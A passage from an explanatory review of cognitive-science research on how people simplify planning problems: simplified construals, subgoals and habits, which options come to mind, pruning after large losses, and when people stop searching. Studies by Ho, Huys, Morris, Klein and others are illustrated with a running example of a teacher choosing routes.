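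VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here c is the set of details the planner includes, and π_c is the best plan she can make using only those details. U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real world, with every detail present, and C(c) is the number of details she has to hold in mind. VOR stands for value of representation.

Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, and the best route through it takes 14 steps. A planner's construal loses one point for each step she takes and one for each obstacle it includes. If she ignores all seven obstacles, she walks into walls and takes ten extra steps, so her construal is worth −24. If she includes all seven, she finds the best route, but the construal is worth only −14 − 7 = −21. If only two obstacles affect the route, including just those two gives −14 − 2 = −16. She should leave out any obstacle whose omission would add less than one step.

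In the first experiment, 161 people went through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of obstacles that the best construal included. But reports of awareness are weak evidence, and people might notice whatever lies near their path. So Ho and colleagues built mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but mattered a lot for planning it. After each maze, people saw two possible locations and had to pick the one that had held an obstacle. The model predicted both how often they were right and how confident they felt.

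Two control groups answered the same questions without planning. One looked at the same mazes for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of crumbs along a route an earlier participant had taken. Together, their answers could not fully explain the planners' memories, and the model still improved the predictions. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could see what information they gathered. People were more likely to uncover the obstacles the model marked as useful, and they looked at them for longer.

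Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten other explanations, such as an obstacle's distance from the route, or the idea that awareness is only a by-product of searching through moves. On all nine measures, leaving out their model worsened the predictions either the most or the second most of all the factors. A more flexible version, with noise settings fitted to each measure, explained 30% to 87% of the differences between obstacles.

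The formula specifies which construal is best, but not how people find it. Seven obstacles allow 128 construals, and to score each one, a planner would have to make a plan with it and then check that plan against the full maze. Scoring them all would take more work than planning once in the full maze. Ho and colleagues leave it to later research to explain how people find good construals. As with subgoals, people must use some method that takes less work and gives roughly the right answer.

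Once a person has a construal, or simplified picture of a problem, she may keep it too long. Psychologists have long known of *functional fixedness*, the difficulty people have in seeing a new use for a familiar object. In *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) explain this rigidity by proposing that people avoid switching construals as well as using complicated ones. In two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, participants could choose between different kinds of construal while planning. A model that included both tendencies accounted for their good choices, their poor choices and their reaction times.

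Suppose the teacher thinks of the city as a tram map, which leaves out a cycle path along the canal. Learning to think of the city by its paths would take five minutes' worth of effort, and the cycle path would save her two minutes a day. If each morning she compares that effort with only one day's saving, she will never switch, although the savings would outweigh the effort within three days. A person who considers too few future occasions can therefore stay rigid even though each of her decisions looks reasonable.

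### Reusing old pieces, and goals that come from habit

Planners also save work by reusing sequences of actions they already know. Suppose the teacher remembers three stretches of five steps each, any of which can be repeated or follow any other. If she builds a ten-step plan only from those, she has nine plans to compare instead of 59,049, though the best plan may not be among the nine.

The score that Solway and colleagues proposed rewards this kind of reuse. Correa and colleagues assume that people plan each journey from scratch, and still find that subgoals help. Practice probably adds to the benefit. When Tomov and colleagues timed 127 people on the subway ring, moves along a practised trip were fastest, the same moves in the opposite direction were slower, and moves across a border between groups were slowest. This suggests that people had stored the practised trips as units of action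 and had also grouped the stations, since only grouping explains why moves across a border were slower than reversed moves.

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, argue that a habit is a sequence of actions that a person has learned to perform as a unit, and that planning decides when to start it. The usual account, in which habit is a stored value for each single action, leaves out such units. On Dezfouli and Balleine's view, the teacher plans to go to school and then walks to the stop, boards and changes trams without deciding on each step. If they are right, a habitual first action should be followed by a habitual second one, and they tested this with a two-stage game.

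The reverse may also happen, with habit choosing a goal and planning working out how to reach it. On Fridays the teacher might head for the large supermarket out of habit, carefully planning a route around the roadworks without asking whether the shop beside the school would do. She would use the latest information to choose her route but not her destination. Keramati's three-stage experiment showed only that habitual choice of goals could not be the whole explanation, so habit may supply some goals and planning others. Habitual goals would be hard to detect from behaviour, because someone who plans well towards one looks like someone who has also planned which goal to pursue.

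### When a subgoal stops serving the goal

A subgoal stands in for the final goal. A planner whose subgoal is to reach the station judges each step by whether it brings her closer to the station. If the station is no longer on a good route to her destination, those judgements are wrong, and she may not notice until she gets to the station. Simon's playground managers had a similar problem, since each judged the playgrounds by a narrower aim than the one they shared.

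Tomov and colleagues produced this kind of mistake in the laboratory. They removed one station from the ring, so the trip from 6 to 1 was shorter through station 7. After practice trips that encouraged the same kind of grouping as before, 53 of 78 people still set off the longer way, through station 5. People who had practised on random trips were significantly less likely to choose the longer way.

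Some of these people may not have known the whole map, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the map on the screen. Even then, 52 of 119 people (44%) took the longer way, compared with 23% and 25% in two control groups that had not had the misleading practice. In the version without a map, 68% had taken the longer way, although different people took part in the two versions. Seeing the better route seems to help without removing the effect of the old grouping. The stakes were also very low, since everyone received a fixed fee and the longer way took only a moment more.

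People do revise their groupings. In the experiment with 127 people, the practice trips changed without warning after trial 103. By then people had come to prefer station 7, but by trial 150 their preference had moved significantly back towards station 5, as the new trips encouraged. A person who needs dozens of trips to notice that a grouping no longer suits them will make many poor journeys in the meantime.

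Reaching a subgoal is a natural time to check the rest of the plan. Correa and colleagues found that people responded more slowly at the places they had named as subgoals. They may have been planning the next stage there, though the experiment was not designed to measure response times. A planner who rechecks the plan at each subgoal can catch a mistake after one stage. But if she considers only how to reach the next subgoal, she will not notice that the whole series leads to a goal she no longer wants.

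A person who takes the long way round may wrongly think the station is a useful place to go, or she may have come to care about reaching it for its own sake. Only in the first case would she drop the subgoal as soon as she learned it was useless. The subway experiments cannot distinguish the two cases, because they recorded only which way people set off, and people were never told that their route was longer. A better test would be to close the station halfway through the journey, tell the traveller, and see whether she still goes there.

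Even a planner with no attachment to her subgoals has a reason not to check them constantly. To find out whether the station is still the best halfway point, she has to compare it with other places, and each candidate in the ten-step problem adds 486 sequences to evaluate. If she checked ten candidates after every step, and each always required 486 sequences, she would evaluate close to 50,000 over the journey, almost as many as in the full search she was trying to avoid.

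## Which options come to mind, and how many

Someone who compares ten possible halfway points has already passed over many others without deciding to. When the teacher wonders what to cook on a Friday, she may think of pasta and then soup, while sardines on toast never occur to her. Much of the decision tree drops out this way before she evaluates anything. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) point out in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* that researchers supply the options in most experiments on choice. Someone who has just missed a train, however, has to think of her own ways to spend the wait.

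### What brings an option to mind

Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, propose that stored values and simulation do different jobs within one decision. Stored values, averaged over past occasions, bring a few options to mind. The person then works out how good each of those would be this time. In its simplest form the proposal is:

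list = the K actions with the highest V̂(a)

choice = the action a on the list with the highest V(a, c)

V̂(a) is the stored, general value of action a, V(a, c) is its value in the present context c, and K is the number of actions on the list. Looking up a stored value takes almost no work, so thousands of actions can be candidates for the list. Calculating V(a, c) takes much more work and is done only for the K actions on the list.

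To test this in a situation where people's usual favourites would be unsuitable, the researchers asked 185 American adults to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food that had crossed their minds, including any they had dismissed at once, and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it in general and how well it suited that evening.

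Of the foods that came to mind, 66% were above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it. For suitability, 49% were above the midpoint and 33% below. But of the foods people chose, 85% were above the midpoint for suitability and 3% below. Once a food had come to mind, general liking did not make people more likely to choose it. The results were similar when 90 people imagined cooking for a friend. In a third experiment, with 105 people, how often someone ate a food predicted whether it came to mind, but less strongly than how much they liked it.

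Nobody knows which foods people failed to think of for these dinners. If the world contains more foods that people like than foods they dislike, liked foods will fill most lists anyway. So Morris and colleagues used the twelve months instead. They gave each month a random value from 1 to 12 points, and people learned the values over 132 choices between pairs of months. For an unrelated question, people then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The best answer is May. The instructions stressed that the points no longer mattered.

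Across three such experiments, with 1,023 people, months that had earned more points still came to mind more often. The effect was small, with fitted slopes implying that the odds of thinking of a 12-point month were about 1.3 to 1.4 times those of thinking of a 1-point month. The very worst months also came to mind somewhat more than middling ones, so standing out seems to help too. Among the months people thought of, points had no detectable effect on which one they chose.

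A larger experiment with 1,787 people complicates the account. For half of them, every month lost points, and a month's value had no detectable effect on whether it came to mind. Perhaps good options and extreme options both come to mind easily, and the two tendencies cancel out when the extreme options are the worst ones. Or perhaps value affects which options come to mind only when it is learned from gains. Morris and colleagues leave the question open.

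They also asked 387 people to name either the dinner they would most want or the one they would least want. People looking for a bad dinner were over six times as likely to think of a food they liked as people looking for a good dinner were to think of one they disliked. People apparently cannot reverse their tendency to think of good options at will, even when the task calls for bad ones. A version with months gave results in the same direction, but they were significant in only one of its two batches of data.

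Besides drawing on stored value, people can search their memory for a feature, such as food that is dry, which probably explains why suitability had some influence on the dinner lists. This works badly for finding months by their third letter, since hardly anyone has stored them in memory that way. All nine experiments depend on people remembering what they had considered. In a pilot, people reported an average of 3.7 foods, and more when they had longer to think, which is at least consistent with their remembering accurately.

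### The first idea an expert has

An experienced person may not need to list options before choosing one. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 American fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. The researchers identified 156 moments at which an officer could have done more than one thing. In 127 of them, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what that type called for. Officers compared options in only 18, and had to invent a response in the remaining 11. They usually decided in under a minute. Klein and colleagues called this a *recognition-primed decision*. According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the model's central claim is that experience lets people come up with a plausible option first.

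Recognition also helped officers notice when something did not fit. One officer took his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the source of the fire, but it had less effect than it should have. The house was also very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues inferred that he had noticed a mismatch with the fires he knew.

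People deliberated more when their experience didn't cover the situation. A fire at an oil pumping station lasted almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen. The officers there compared options at 8 of 22 decision points, against 10 of 134 in the other incidents. Much of that deliberation was in groups, though, which may have encouraged it.

The interviews show how officers remembered deciding. Some incidents were more than five years old, and the officers seldom felt that they had made a choice, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives. To their credit, the interviewers looked for deliberate comparisons first and turned to other explanations only when they found none. But they did not score the decisions, so the study cannot show that an officer's first idea was usually a good one.

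Chess is better for that purpose, because strong players and computers can rate each move. One hypothesis, *take the first*, is that experienced people think of few options, that the first tends to be the best, and that they do well to choose it. In a 2022 study of 34 tournament players, some of them grandmasters, the quality of moves fell from the first a player thought of to the third, which supported the hypothesis. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with 92 players, mostly of lower rank, in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*. For each of four positions, players had 15 seconds to enter a move, 45 seconds to add others, and four minutes to work out the consequences and choose the best.

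This time the first move was not significantly better than the later ones. After the four minutes, players stayed with their first move in 37% of cases. Raab and colleagues regard that as evidence that players relied on the take-the-first rule, but players chose a different move most of the time. Stronger players also listed more moves, although the researchers had expected them to list fewer. The researchers conclude that the rule becomes reliable only at a high level of skill. That is plausible, but it rests on comparing a small study with a larger one, both using the same four positions.

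### First guesses in unfamiliar puzzles

People have no stored values for actions in a puzzle they have never seen, but they still start from something better than a random guess. In the Virtual Tools game, a player picks one of a few tools and places it in a simulated physical scene to, for example, tip something over or launch it into a container. If there were three tools and 1,000 places to put each, there would be 3,000 possible first moves. Yet *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen et al., 2020) reports that people solve a wide range of these puzzles in a handful of attempts.

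They explain this with a model called "Sample, Simulate, Update". The model samples a possible action from prior expectations about what tends to work, then simulates the result. After a real attempt, it updates those expectations based on what happened. Suppose a player has to knock a ball off a shelf. She would think of dropping a heavy block near the ball before she thought of putting it in the far corner. If she pictures the block landing short, she can move it before trying. If the real block bounces away, she learns something her mental picture left out.

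The model captured human performance across 30 levels of the game. A good fit does not prove that people go through the same steps, but related work supports the order of those steps. *Simulation and heuristics in flexible tool use* reports that people seem to choose the first tool and its position with fast rules of thumb, then refine their solution through several rounds of mental simulation and real attempts. As with the dinners, people use general knowledge to come up with candidates with little effort, then put more effort into improving them. Here the general knowledge is about how objects behave, so players can also use it on puzzles they have never seen.

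### Why a few may be enough

Morris and colleagues used a simulation to work out how many options a planner should consider, with a fixed time budget, an idea they took from Vul, Goodman and colleagues. Their simulated planner chooses repeatedly among 1,000 actions. Looking up stored values takes no time, working out an action's value in the present context takes one unit, and carrying out an action takes 25. The budget is 1,025 units, enough to evaluate every action once and then act once.

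The table gives an example in which the correlation between general value and present value is 0.5. Rewards are in standard deviations above the average action's reward.

| Actions examined before each choice | Choices within the budget | Average reward per choice | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (take the highest stored value) | 41 | 1.62 | 66 |
| 5 | 34 | 2.44 | 83 |
| All 1,000 | 1 | 3.24 | 3 |

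Examining every action gives the best single choice but by far the lowest total reward. In the simulations, the best list had between 2 and 12 actions when the correlation between stored and actual values was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. When the correlation was perfect, the planner did best to rely on its stored values and examine nothing. Lists chosen by stored value did much better than random ones.

The result depends on how long an action takes compared with examining one. When the simulation had only 20 possible actions, and taking one lasted 100 times as long as examining it, looking at all of them was almost as good as using a short list. Morris and colleagues did not intend the simulation to cover decisions that people make once in a lifetime, so the teacher should look at more than five flats.

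Their planner also gets an option's exact present value, which real people do not. Suppose the teacher has to choose between two unfamiliar routes, and each time she imagines the journey she has a 70% chance of picking the better one. If she goes by the majority of several imagined journeys, she is right 70% of the time after one, 78% after three and 84% after five. The first imagined journey raises her chances from 50% to 70%, and the next two together add only 8 percentage points. If travelling takes as long as ten imagined journeys, she makes the most good choices per hour by imagining one. If it takes as long as 25, the best number is three, and if it takes as long as 100, the best number is eleven. These figures assume that her errors are independent. If she wrongly believes that the bridge is open, she will repeat that mistake in every imagined journey.

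### Many options briefly, or a few in depth

A person with limited time can look at many options briefly or a few thoroughly, a choice researchers call the *breadth–depth dilemma*. Suppose the teacher has time for twelve visits to flats. The flats' worth varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and she picks the one with the best average impression. The table gives her expected result for two sizes of error in a single visit, assuming that worth and errors both follow a bell curve. "Gain" is how much better than average her chosen flat really is, and "overrating" is how much her impression of it exceeds its worth.

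| Flats × visits to each | Gain, error of 10 | Overrating, error of 10 | Gain, error of 30 | Overrating, error of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 46.4 |
| 6 × 2 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 24.3 |
| 4 × 3 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 15.4 |
| 3 × 4 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 10.6 |

When one visit is fairly informative, she gets the best flat by seeing all twelve once. When she learns little from each visit, she does slightly better by seeing six flats twice. How she divides her visits affects her disappointment far more than it affects the quality of the flat she gets, because with several visits to each flat on a short list, she knows much better what she is getting.

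The case for depth is stronger when a plan has several steps, because each extra option multiplies the work at every later step. A planner who can examine about a thousand sequences can look three steps ahead with ten options at each step, or ten steps ahead with two. Kuperwajs and colleagues summarise theoretical work showing that the best policy in large trees is to sample a few options at each level and so reach the deep levels. Sampling broadly is marginally better in poor environments, or when the planner can take only a few samples in total. People's short lists are consistent with these results about ideal planners, but the lists might also be short simply because nothing else came to mind.

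### What a short list keeps out

The flat table shows that considering only a few options gives some protection, since the best of a few is less likely to rank first because of a lucky error. It also matters where the options come from. The neighbour found flats with enormous cellars because she searched for whatever scored well on her sheet. If options come to mind because they worked out well before, such a flat will seldom occur to anyone, however high it would score. None of the experiments above tested this, and the protection is only partial, because a stored value can be wrong too. An overrated restaurant may come to mind every Friday. The person can still catch the mistake when she considers how good it would be this time, unless she makes the same mistake again.

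Considering only the few options that come to mind does the most harm on unusual occasions, when an option that is generally mediocre would be ideal. When people imagined having had dental surgery, a third of the foods they thought of were poor choices for that evening, and each took up a place on a list of about four. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015) warn in *Option generation in decision making* that the way a person pictures a problem can also exclude good options. For example, the teacher's tram map left out the canal path.

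Such gaps can last because sardines that never come to mind are never cooked, so their stored value stays low. In the same way, the teacher might never discover a better bus because she had underrated it.

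## Which possibilities get examined, and when people stop

Even a short list of options can be too much to think through fully. If the teacher has thought of four places for a summer trip, she will work through a few of the possible plans in detail, barely consider the rest, and at some point stop and book a ticket. Researchers cannot observe this thinking directly, so they infer it from people's choices or design tasks that make the search visible.

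### Abandoning a path after a large loss

A planner saves effort by *pruning*, or dropping a branch without fully examining it. Some chess programs can do this without risk of missing a better move. Kuperwajs and colleagues explain that Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, stopped examining a move once it found a line of play proving that move worse than one it had already examined. People rarely have such proof. The teacher may rule out an island because the ferry is expensive, and never learn that a friend there would lend her a house.

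Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested whether people prune like this even when it costs them money. Forty-six volunteers in London learned to move between six boxes on a screen. In each box, they could press one of two keys, each of which always led to the same other box and won or lost the same sum. Ordinary moves won or lost 20 pence, one kind won 140 pence, and some lost a large sum, which was 140, 100 or 70 pence depending on the volunteer's group. In each round, people started from a random box and had two to eight moves to earn as much as they could. With eight moves, there were 256 possible sequences.

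The table shows two of the routes open to someone who starts from box 3 with three moves.

| Route from box 3 | Total if the large loss is 140 | Total if it is 100 | Total if it is 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes 4, 2, 3 (−20, +20, −20) | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Boxes 6, 1, 2 (large loss, −20, +140) | −20 | +20 | +50 |

Someone who stops thinking at the large loss never counts the 140 pence that follows it, so she takes the safe route. This costs her nothing in the 140 group, because an equally good route always avoids the loss. On this problem, it costs her 40 pence in the 100 group and 70 pence in the 70 group.

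Huys and colleagues described pruning with a formula:

value of a move = its reward + (1 − γ) × value of the best continuation

Here γ is the probability that the planner stops at that point and treats everything beyond it as worth zero. The formula uses one probability after a large loss and another after any other move. Suppose someone in the 100 group has a 10% chance of stopping after any move. The route through the loss is then worth −4.6 to her and the safe route −18.2, so she accepts the loss. If her chance of stopping after a large loss is 40% instead, the route through the loss is worth −36.4 and she takes the safe route.

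For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. This tendency, called pruning, was about as strong in the group that lost the most by it as in the group that lost nothing by it. A model that follows every sequence to its end matched 77% of people's choices, compared with 91% for the best model, which included pruning.

Part of that improvement came from a learned attraction to boxes that had usually led to something good, which the best model included alongside pruning. With one move left in box 6, the right choice is box 3, which wins 20 pence. About 40% of the time people went to box 1 and lost 20 pence, apparently because box 1 usually leads on to the 140-pence gain.

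People might also examine these routes fully but avoid them because they mind losses more than they enjoy gains. Huys and colleagues found that people weighed the large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain. Even after the researchers allowed for this, models with pruning fit the choices better than models without it.

The researchers concluded that pruning is a reflex, like a pigeon's pecking at a light that signals food even when every peck cancels the food. They based this on the finding that people pruned about equally in all three groups. But each group had only 15 or 16 people, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. People could also overcome the tendency. In the 70 group, they took the loss when they started from box 3 with three moves, but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem.

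Roiser, one of the authors, reports that in a later brain-imaging study every participant planned worse when the best sequence required accepting a large loss. In the original experiment, volunteers who reported more symptoms of low mood pruned more after large losses, although all were healthy and had low symptom scores. Huys and colleagues had predicted this link from a theory about serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, but they did not measure serotonin, and neither did *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*.

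In a follow-up study, *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (2015), Huys, Lally and colleagues examined how people combine pruning with splitting a sequence into pieces and reusing solutions from memory. A commentary on it, *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time* (2015), describes a five-step problem on which participants preferred a path worth 60 points to the best one, worth 70. They gave up a seventh of the reward but avoided much of the work of comparing 32 sequences.

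People can also drop a branch because its outcome is unlikely. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, people steered a spaceship between planets for three steps. At each step they could choose an action with a certain outcome or one with three possible outcomes, and they tended to ignore the improbable outcomes. Three uncertain actions in a row can produce 27 sequences of outcomes. Someone who considers only the likeliest outcome at each step has one sequence to think about, which occurs 73% of the time if that outcome has a 90% chance at every step, but only one time in eight if it has a 50% chance.

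It is less clear what value people assign to a branch they have dropped. The pruning formula counts it as zero, while the planner in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* uses a stored value, as in plan-until-habit. Huys and colleagues found that adding stored values to their model did not improve it, but Keramati's players did seem to use them.

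### Planning as a choice of what to think about next

In 2022 a group of researchers, most of them at Princeton University, proposed a way to work out which branches a planner should examine and when she should stop. They treated planning as a sequential problem in its own right, with states, actions and rewards:

- A state is what the planner knows so far, meaning the part of the decision tree she has examined and the rewards she has found there.
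- An action is either to look at one more place in the tree or to stop and carry out the best plan found.
- Each look costs a fixed amount, λ. When she stops, she receives the expected value of her best plan, which is the sum of the rewards she has seen on it and the average reward for each place she has not looked at.

The best way to plan is the one that earns the most after subtracting the cost of looking.

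Suppose the teacher knows one route that is worth +5. She has not examined another, which is equally likely to be worth −10, −5, +5 or +10. The unexamined route is worth zero on average, so without looking she would take the known one. Looking changes her choice only if she finds a +10, which happens one time in four and makes her 5 points better off. Looking therefore gains her 1.25 points on average, and it is worthwhile only if that gain outweighs the effort. The table repeats the calculation for other values of the known route.

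| Known route | Expected result without looking | Expected result after one look | Gain from looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| +5 | 5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| +10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Once she has found a +10, she should stop looking, however little effort another look takes, because the other route cannot beat it. Looking helps most when the two routes seem equally good, and less as the gap between them widens.

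Stopping at "good enough" follows from the same figures. Suppose the teacher has many unexamined routes and loses 2 points each time she examines one. While her best route is worth 0, examining another would gain her 3.75 points on average, so she continues. Once she finds a +5, the average gain falls to 1.25, so she takes the +5 although there is probably a +10 among the rest. If she lost only 1 point per look, she would hold out for the +10. The number of points she loses per look determines her aspiration level. Simon doubted that people could estimate what further search would bring them, and the teacher can do so only because she knows the four possible values and their probabilities.

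A planner who judges each look only by what it would gain on its own can stop too early. Suppose she already has a route worth +10, and an unexamined route has two stops, each equally likely to be worth −10, −5, +5 or +10. A single look seems useless, because even if the first stop is worth +10, the new route's expected value is only 10, no better than what she has. But if the first stop is good, a second look may reveal a total of 15 or 20. If each look takes away half a point, a planner who allows for the second look still gains half a point on average by starting.

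### Search orders and stopping rules

Computer scientists have long used simpler procedures that need no such calculation. In *breadth-first search*, the teacher checks the first stop on every route, then the second stop on every route, and so on. In *depth-first search*, she follows one route to its end before considering another. In *best-first search*, she looks further along whichever route seems best so far, so she leaves a route after a bad stop and returns to it if the others turn out worse.

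None of these orders tells her when to stop. Psychologists have proposed four rules that limit the search:

| Rule | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| Satisficing | Stops when the expected value of a route passes a fixed level |
| Best versus next | Stops when the best route is far enough ahead of the second best |
| Pruning | Drops a route when its expected value falls below a fixed level |
| Depth limit | Ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps |

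*Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* gives evidence that people plan only to a limited depth. Its participants traced a path through discs scrolling down a touchscreen, scoring more for larger discs. They looked less far ahead when they recalculated their path more often, as if they could do only a fixed amount of thinking.

The Princeton group combined the three orders with every possible selection of the four rules, which gives 3 × 2^4, or 48, models of how people plan. People do not apply rules exactly, so in each model the planner only becomes more likely to stop as the case for stopping grows:

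probability of stopping = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

f = a × (value of the best route) + b × (lead over the second-best route) + c

A planner is a satisficer if a is large and b is zero, and it follows the best-versus-next rule if b is large and a is zero. The researchers could then test whether any of the 48 models described people better than the optimal planner did.

### Watching people search with a mouse

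Researchers designed a task to make people's search visible. Participants moved a cartoon spider across a web of circles for three steps, collecting −10, −5, +5 or +10 points at each circle. The points were hidden until the participant clicked on a circle, and each click meant a three-second wait. At first, people could click only on circles next to the start or next to one they had already uncovered. They could stop clicking and move the spider at any time, and they earned a cent for every two points.

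In the first experiment, the optimal planner behaved much like best-first search. The 95 participants did too, since 81.5% of their clicks continued a route that was at least as good as any other at that moment, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. On average, participants earned 0.92 points fewer than the best possible result for the number of clicks they made, and 4.94 more than random clicking.

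The model of optimal planning also predicts who should depart from best-first search. When the cost of looking is high, a planner should decide quickly, and exploring the route that is currently best is most likely to let her do so. When the cost is low, she can keep looking for an exceptional route, and a completely unexplored one is more likely to be exceptional than one she already knows to be fairly good. As predicted, people who clicked more followed best-first search less closely (a correlation of −0.48, or −0.35 after correcting for a bias in the measure).

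People stopped sooner when the best route was good, as a satisficer would, and when it was well ahead of the next best. Its lead mattered about twice as much as its value for people, but nearly five times as much for the optimal planner, so people gave the lead too little weight. The optimal planner was the best-fitting model for 45 people, a version of best-first search for 41, and other models for the remaining nine. Best-first search came close to the best possible result in this web, so it was hard to tell apart from the optimal planner.

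A second experiment, with 298 people, distinguished between the search orders by varying where large gains and losses could appear. Each person chose among four routes of five circles. The large values could appear only on the first circle of each route in one version, only on the last in another, and anywhere in a third. In the version with large values at the end, the last circle was worth +20 two times in three and −40 otherwise, and every other circle was worth +1 or −1. Following one route to its end would therefore usually find +20 in five clicks, while a breadth-first search would take 16 nearly useless clicks before reaching a circle that mattered.

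The best order was therefore depth-first when the large amounts were at the end, breadth-first when they were at the start, and best-first when they could be anywhere. People changed their order to suit each version. The optimal planner predicted their clicks best in the first two versions, but best-first search with the best-versus-next rule predicted them better in the third.

Participants readily looked past small early losses to reach large late rewards, which is surprising given how often people neglect the long term elsewhere. The researchers suggest that practice explains this, because participants played many rounds and saw each result immediately, which real life seldom allows. The finding also suggests that pruning may not be a fixed reflex, but the early losses were only a single point, so people may still prune reflexively when a loss is as large as those Huys and colleagues used.

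A large loss also has different implications for planning in the two tasks. On the spider's web, a route that begins with −10 ends above zero only 3 times in 16, and an unexplored route is better on average, so it is sensible to abandon the first route. In the task with six boxes, people had learned that some large losses led to the 140 pence. They may have been applying a rule that works in most situations to one where it does not.

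### Searching forwards by default

In the third experiment, the 291 participants could click on any circle at any time. When the amounts grew with each step, up to 18 points at the end, the best plan was to look at the last circles first and work backwards. Most people clicked on one of the last circles first.

When the amounts were the same size everywhere, the optimal planner could begin equally well with the first circles or the second, but people strongly preferred the first. They clicked on a circle next to the start, or next to one they had already uncovered, 92.4% of the time, against 75.5% for the optimal planner. This was the clearest departure from the optimum, but it hurt their performance only slightly, since a planner that only searches forwards does almost as well as the optimal one in that version.

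The preference for searching forwards also appeared in the fourth experiment, where 93 people acted as travel agents who had to find a cheap route across an island with 11 cities. A night in each city cost $25, $35, $50 or $100, and they had to type a city's name to see its price. The optimal planner predicted their searches best once the researchers added this preference. Without it, breadth-first search predicted them better, because it always moves forwards. People looked up a city out of order 7.2% of the time, and more often when doing so was more useful.

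One plausible reason for the habit is that, outside the laboratory, people often cannot tell which situations they could reach until they have imagined the steps that lead there. Another is that it is easier to imagine what an action would cause than to work out which action could have caused a given result. For example, the teacher can more easily picture where a train from her station goes than list every way of reaching a mountain village.

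In seven of the eight versions of the task across the four experiments, the optimal planner predicted people's clicks better than any of the 48 simpler models. Part of its advantage came from its stopping rule, which depends on all the values a route might still have, not only their average. Giving the simpler models a similar rule improved them considerably, but the optimal planner still predicted clicks better in six of the eight versions.

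This does not mean that people compute the optimal plan. To find the best policy for the spider's web, a computer had to work through more than four billion possible states of knowledge. Judging each click only by its immediate gain is a much easier calculation, but a model that did this earned less and predicted people poorly. The researchers think people may learn good ways of planning from experience, though they cannot explain how anyone learns them so quickly.

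### What clicks can show about thought

Clicks give far more information about how people search than their choices do. The spider has eight possible routes, but a person could uncover the circles in over 2.7 billion orders, so very different searches can end in the same move. Asking people to think aloud gives some of the information that choices leave out, but what they say is only indirectly related to their thinking.

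Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that clicking to gather information is an action in the world, whereas planning requires people to simulate outcomes themselves. In the spider's web, every uncovered number stays on the screen, so people don't have to remember it. The three-second wait also makes each look slower than a step of mental simulation. People who plan in their heads might examine more places but forget some of them, and might drop routes because they have lost track of them.

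Some results suggest people brought their usual ways of planning to the task. They searched forwards even though nothing required it, and they moved away from routes after large losses, as people do in experiments where they plan in their heads. Another objection is that people usually alternate between thinking and acting, whereas this task made them finish searching before they moved. When the researchers let people mix the two, participants did so on only 3.9% of trials. But the spider always went where people sent it, and when actions don't always work as intended, it may be better to take a step and see what happens before planning further.

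The clicking task also leaves out estimation error. Each click reveals the true number of points, so a person who stops at a +10 has not overestimated it. The teacher who imagines a week on the island has only her own estimate of how good it would be, which could be wrong. The clicks can therefore show how people decide where to look, but not how they handle errors in their own estimates.

*Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* (Amir, Tyomkin and Hart, 2022) recorded how people searched in a task where they had to judge the positions themselves. It showed 915 people an unfinished game in which players try to get several marks in a row, and asked for the move that would force a win. Participants could try out moves for both sides on a practice board. A standard search program had to examine about 2,000 times as many positions on the hardest board as on the easiest (97,098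 against 49). People tried between 21 and 40 moves on average whatever the board, and their success rate fell only two- to threefold. The participants were paid online workers, who had a reason to finish quickly, but they still had a fair chance of finding the winning move after examining only a small part of the tree.

Players kept the search small partly by scoring squares, giving more credit to squares that served several winning lines at once. They also concentrated on lines that ran through their own last move, which Amir and colleagues call a "shutter". People who had made the opening moves themselves tried a narrower range of next moves than people who started from the same position with those moves already on the board. Skill may explain some of that difference, since the comparison included only players who found the right opening moves. In simulations, a narrow shutter beat a wider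 one under most conditions. But players with a narrower shutter were more likely to overlook a winning move by their opponent, which makes a line of play look better than it is.

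## How far ahead people look in new games, familiar games and long projects

A board game player has to combine several of these methods to choose a move. She thinks of a few options, simulates some of them, judges the resulting positions and decides when to stop. Games are a good place to measure how far ahead people look because researchers can give hundreds of people the same game, vary how much they practice and compare each move with the best one available. It is much less clear what these measurements mean for projects that last weeks or years.

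### Judging a game before playing it

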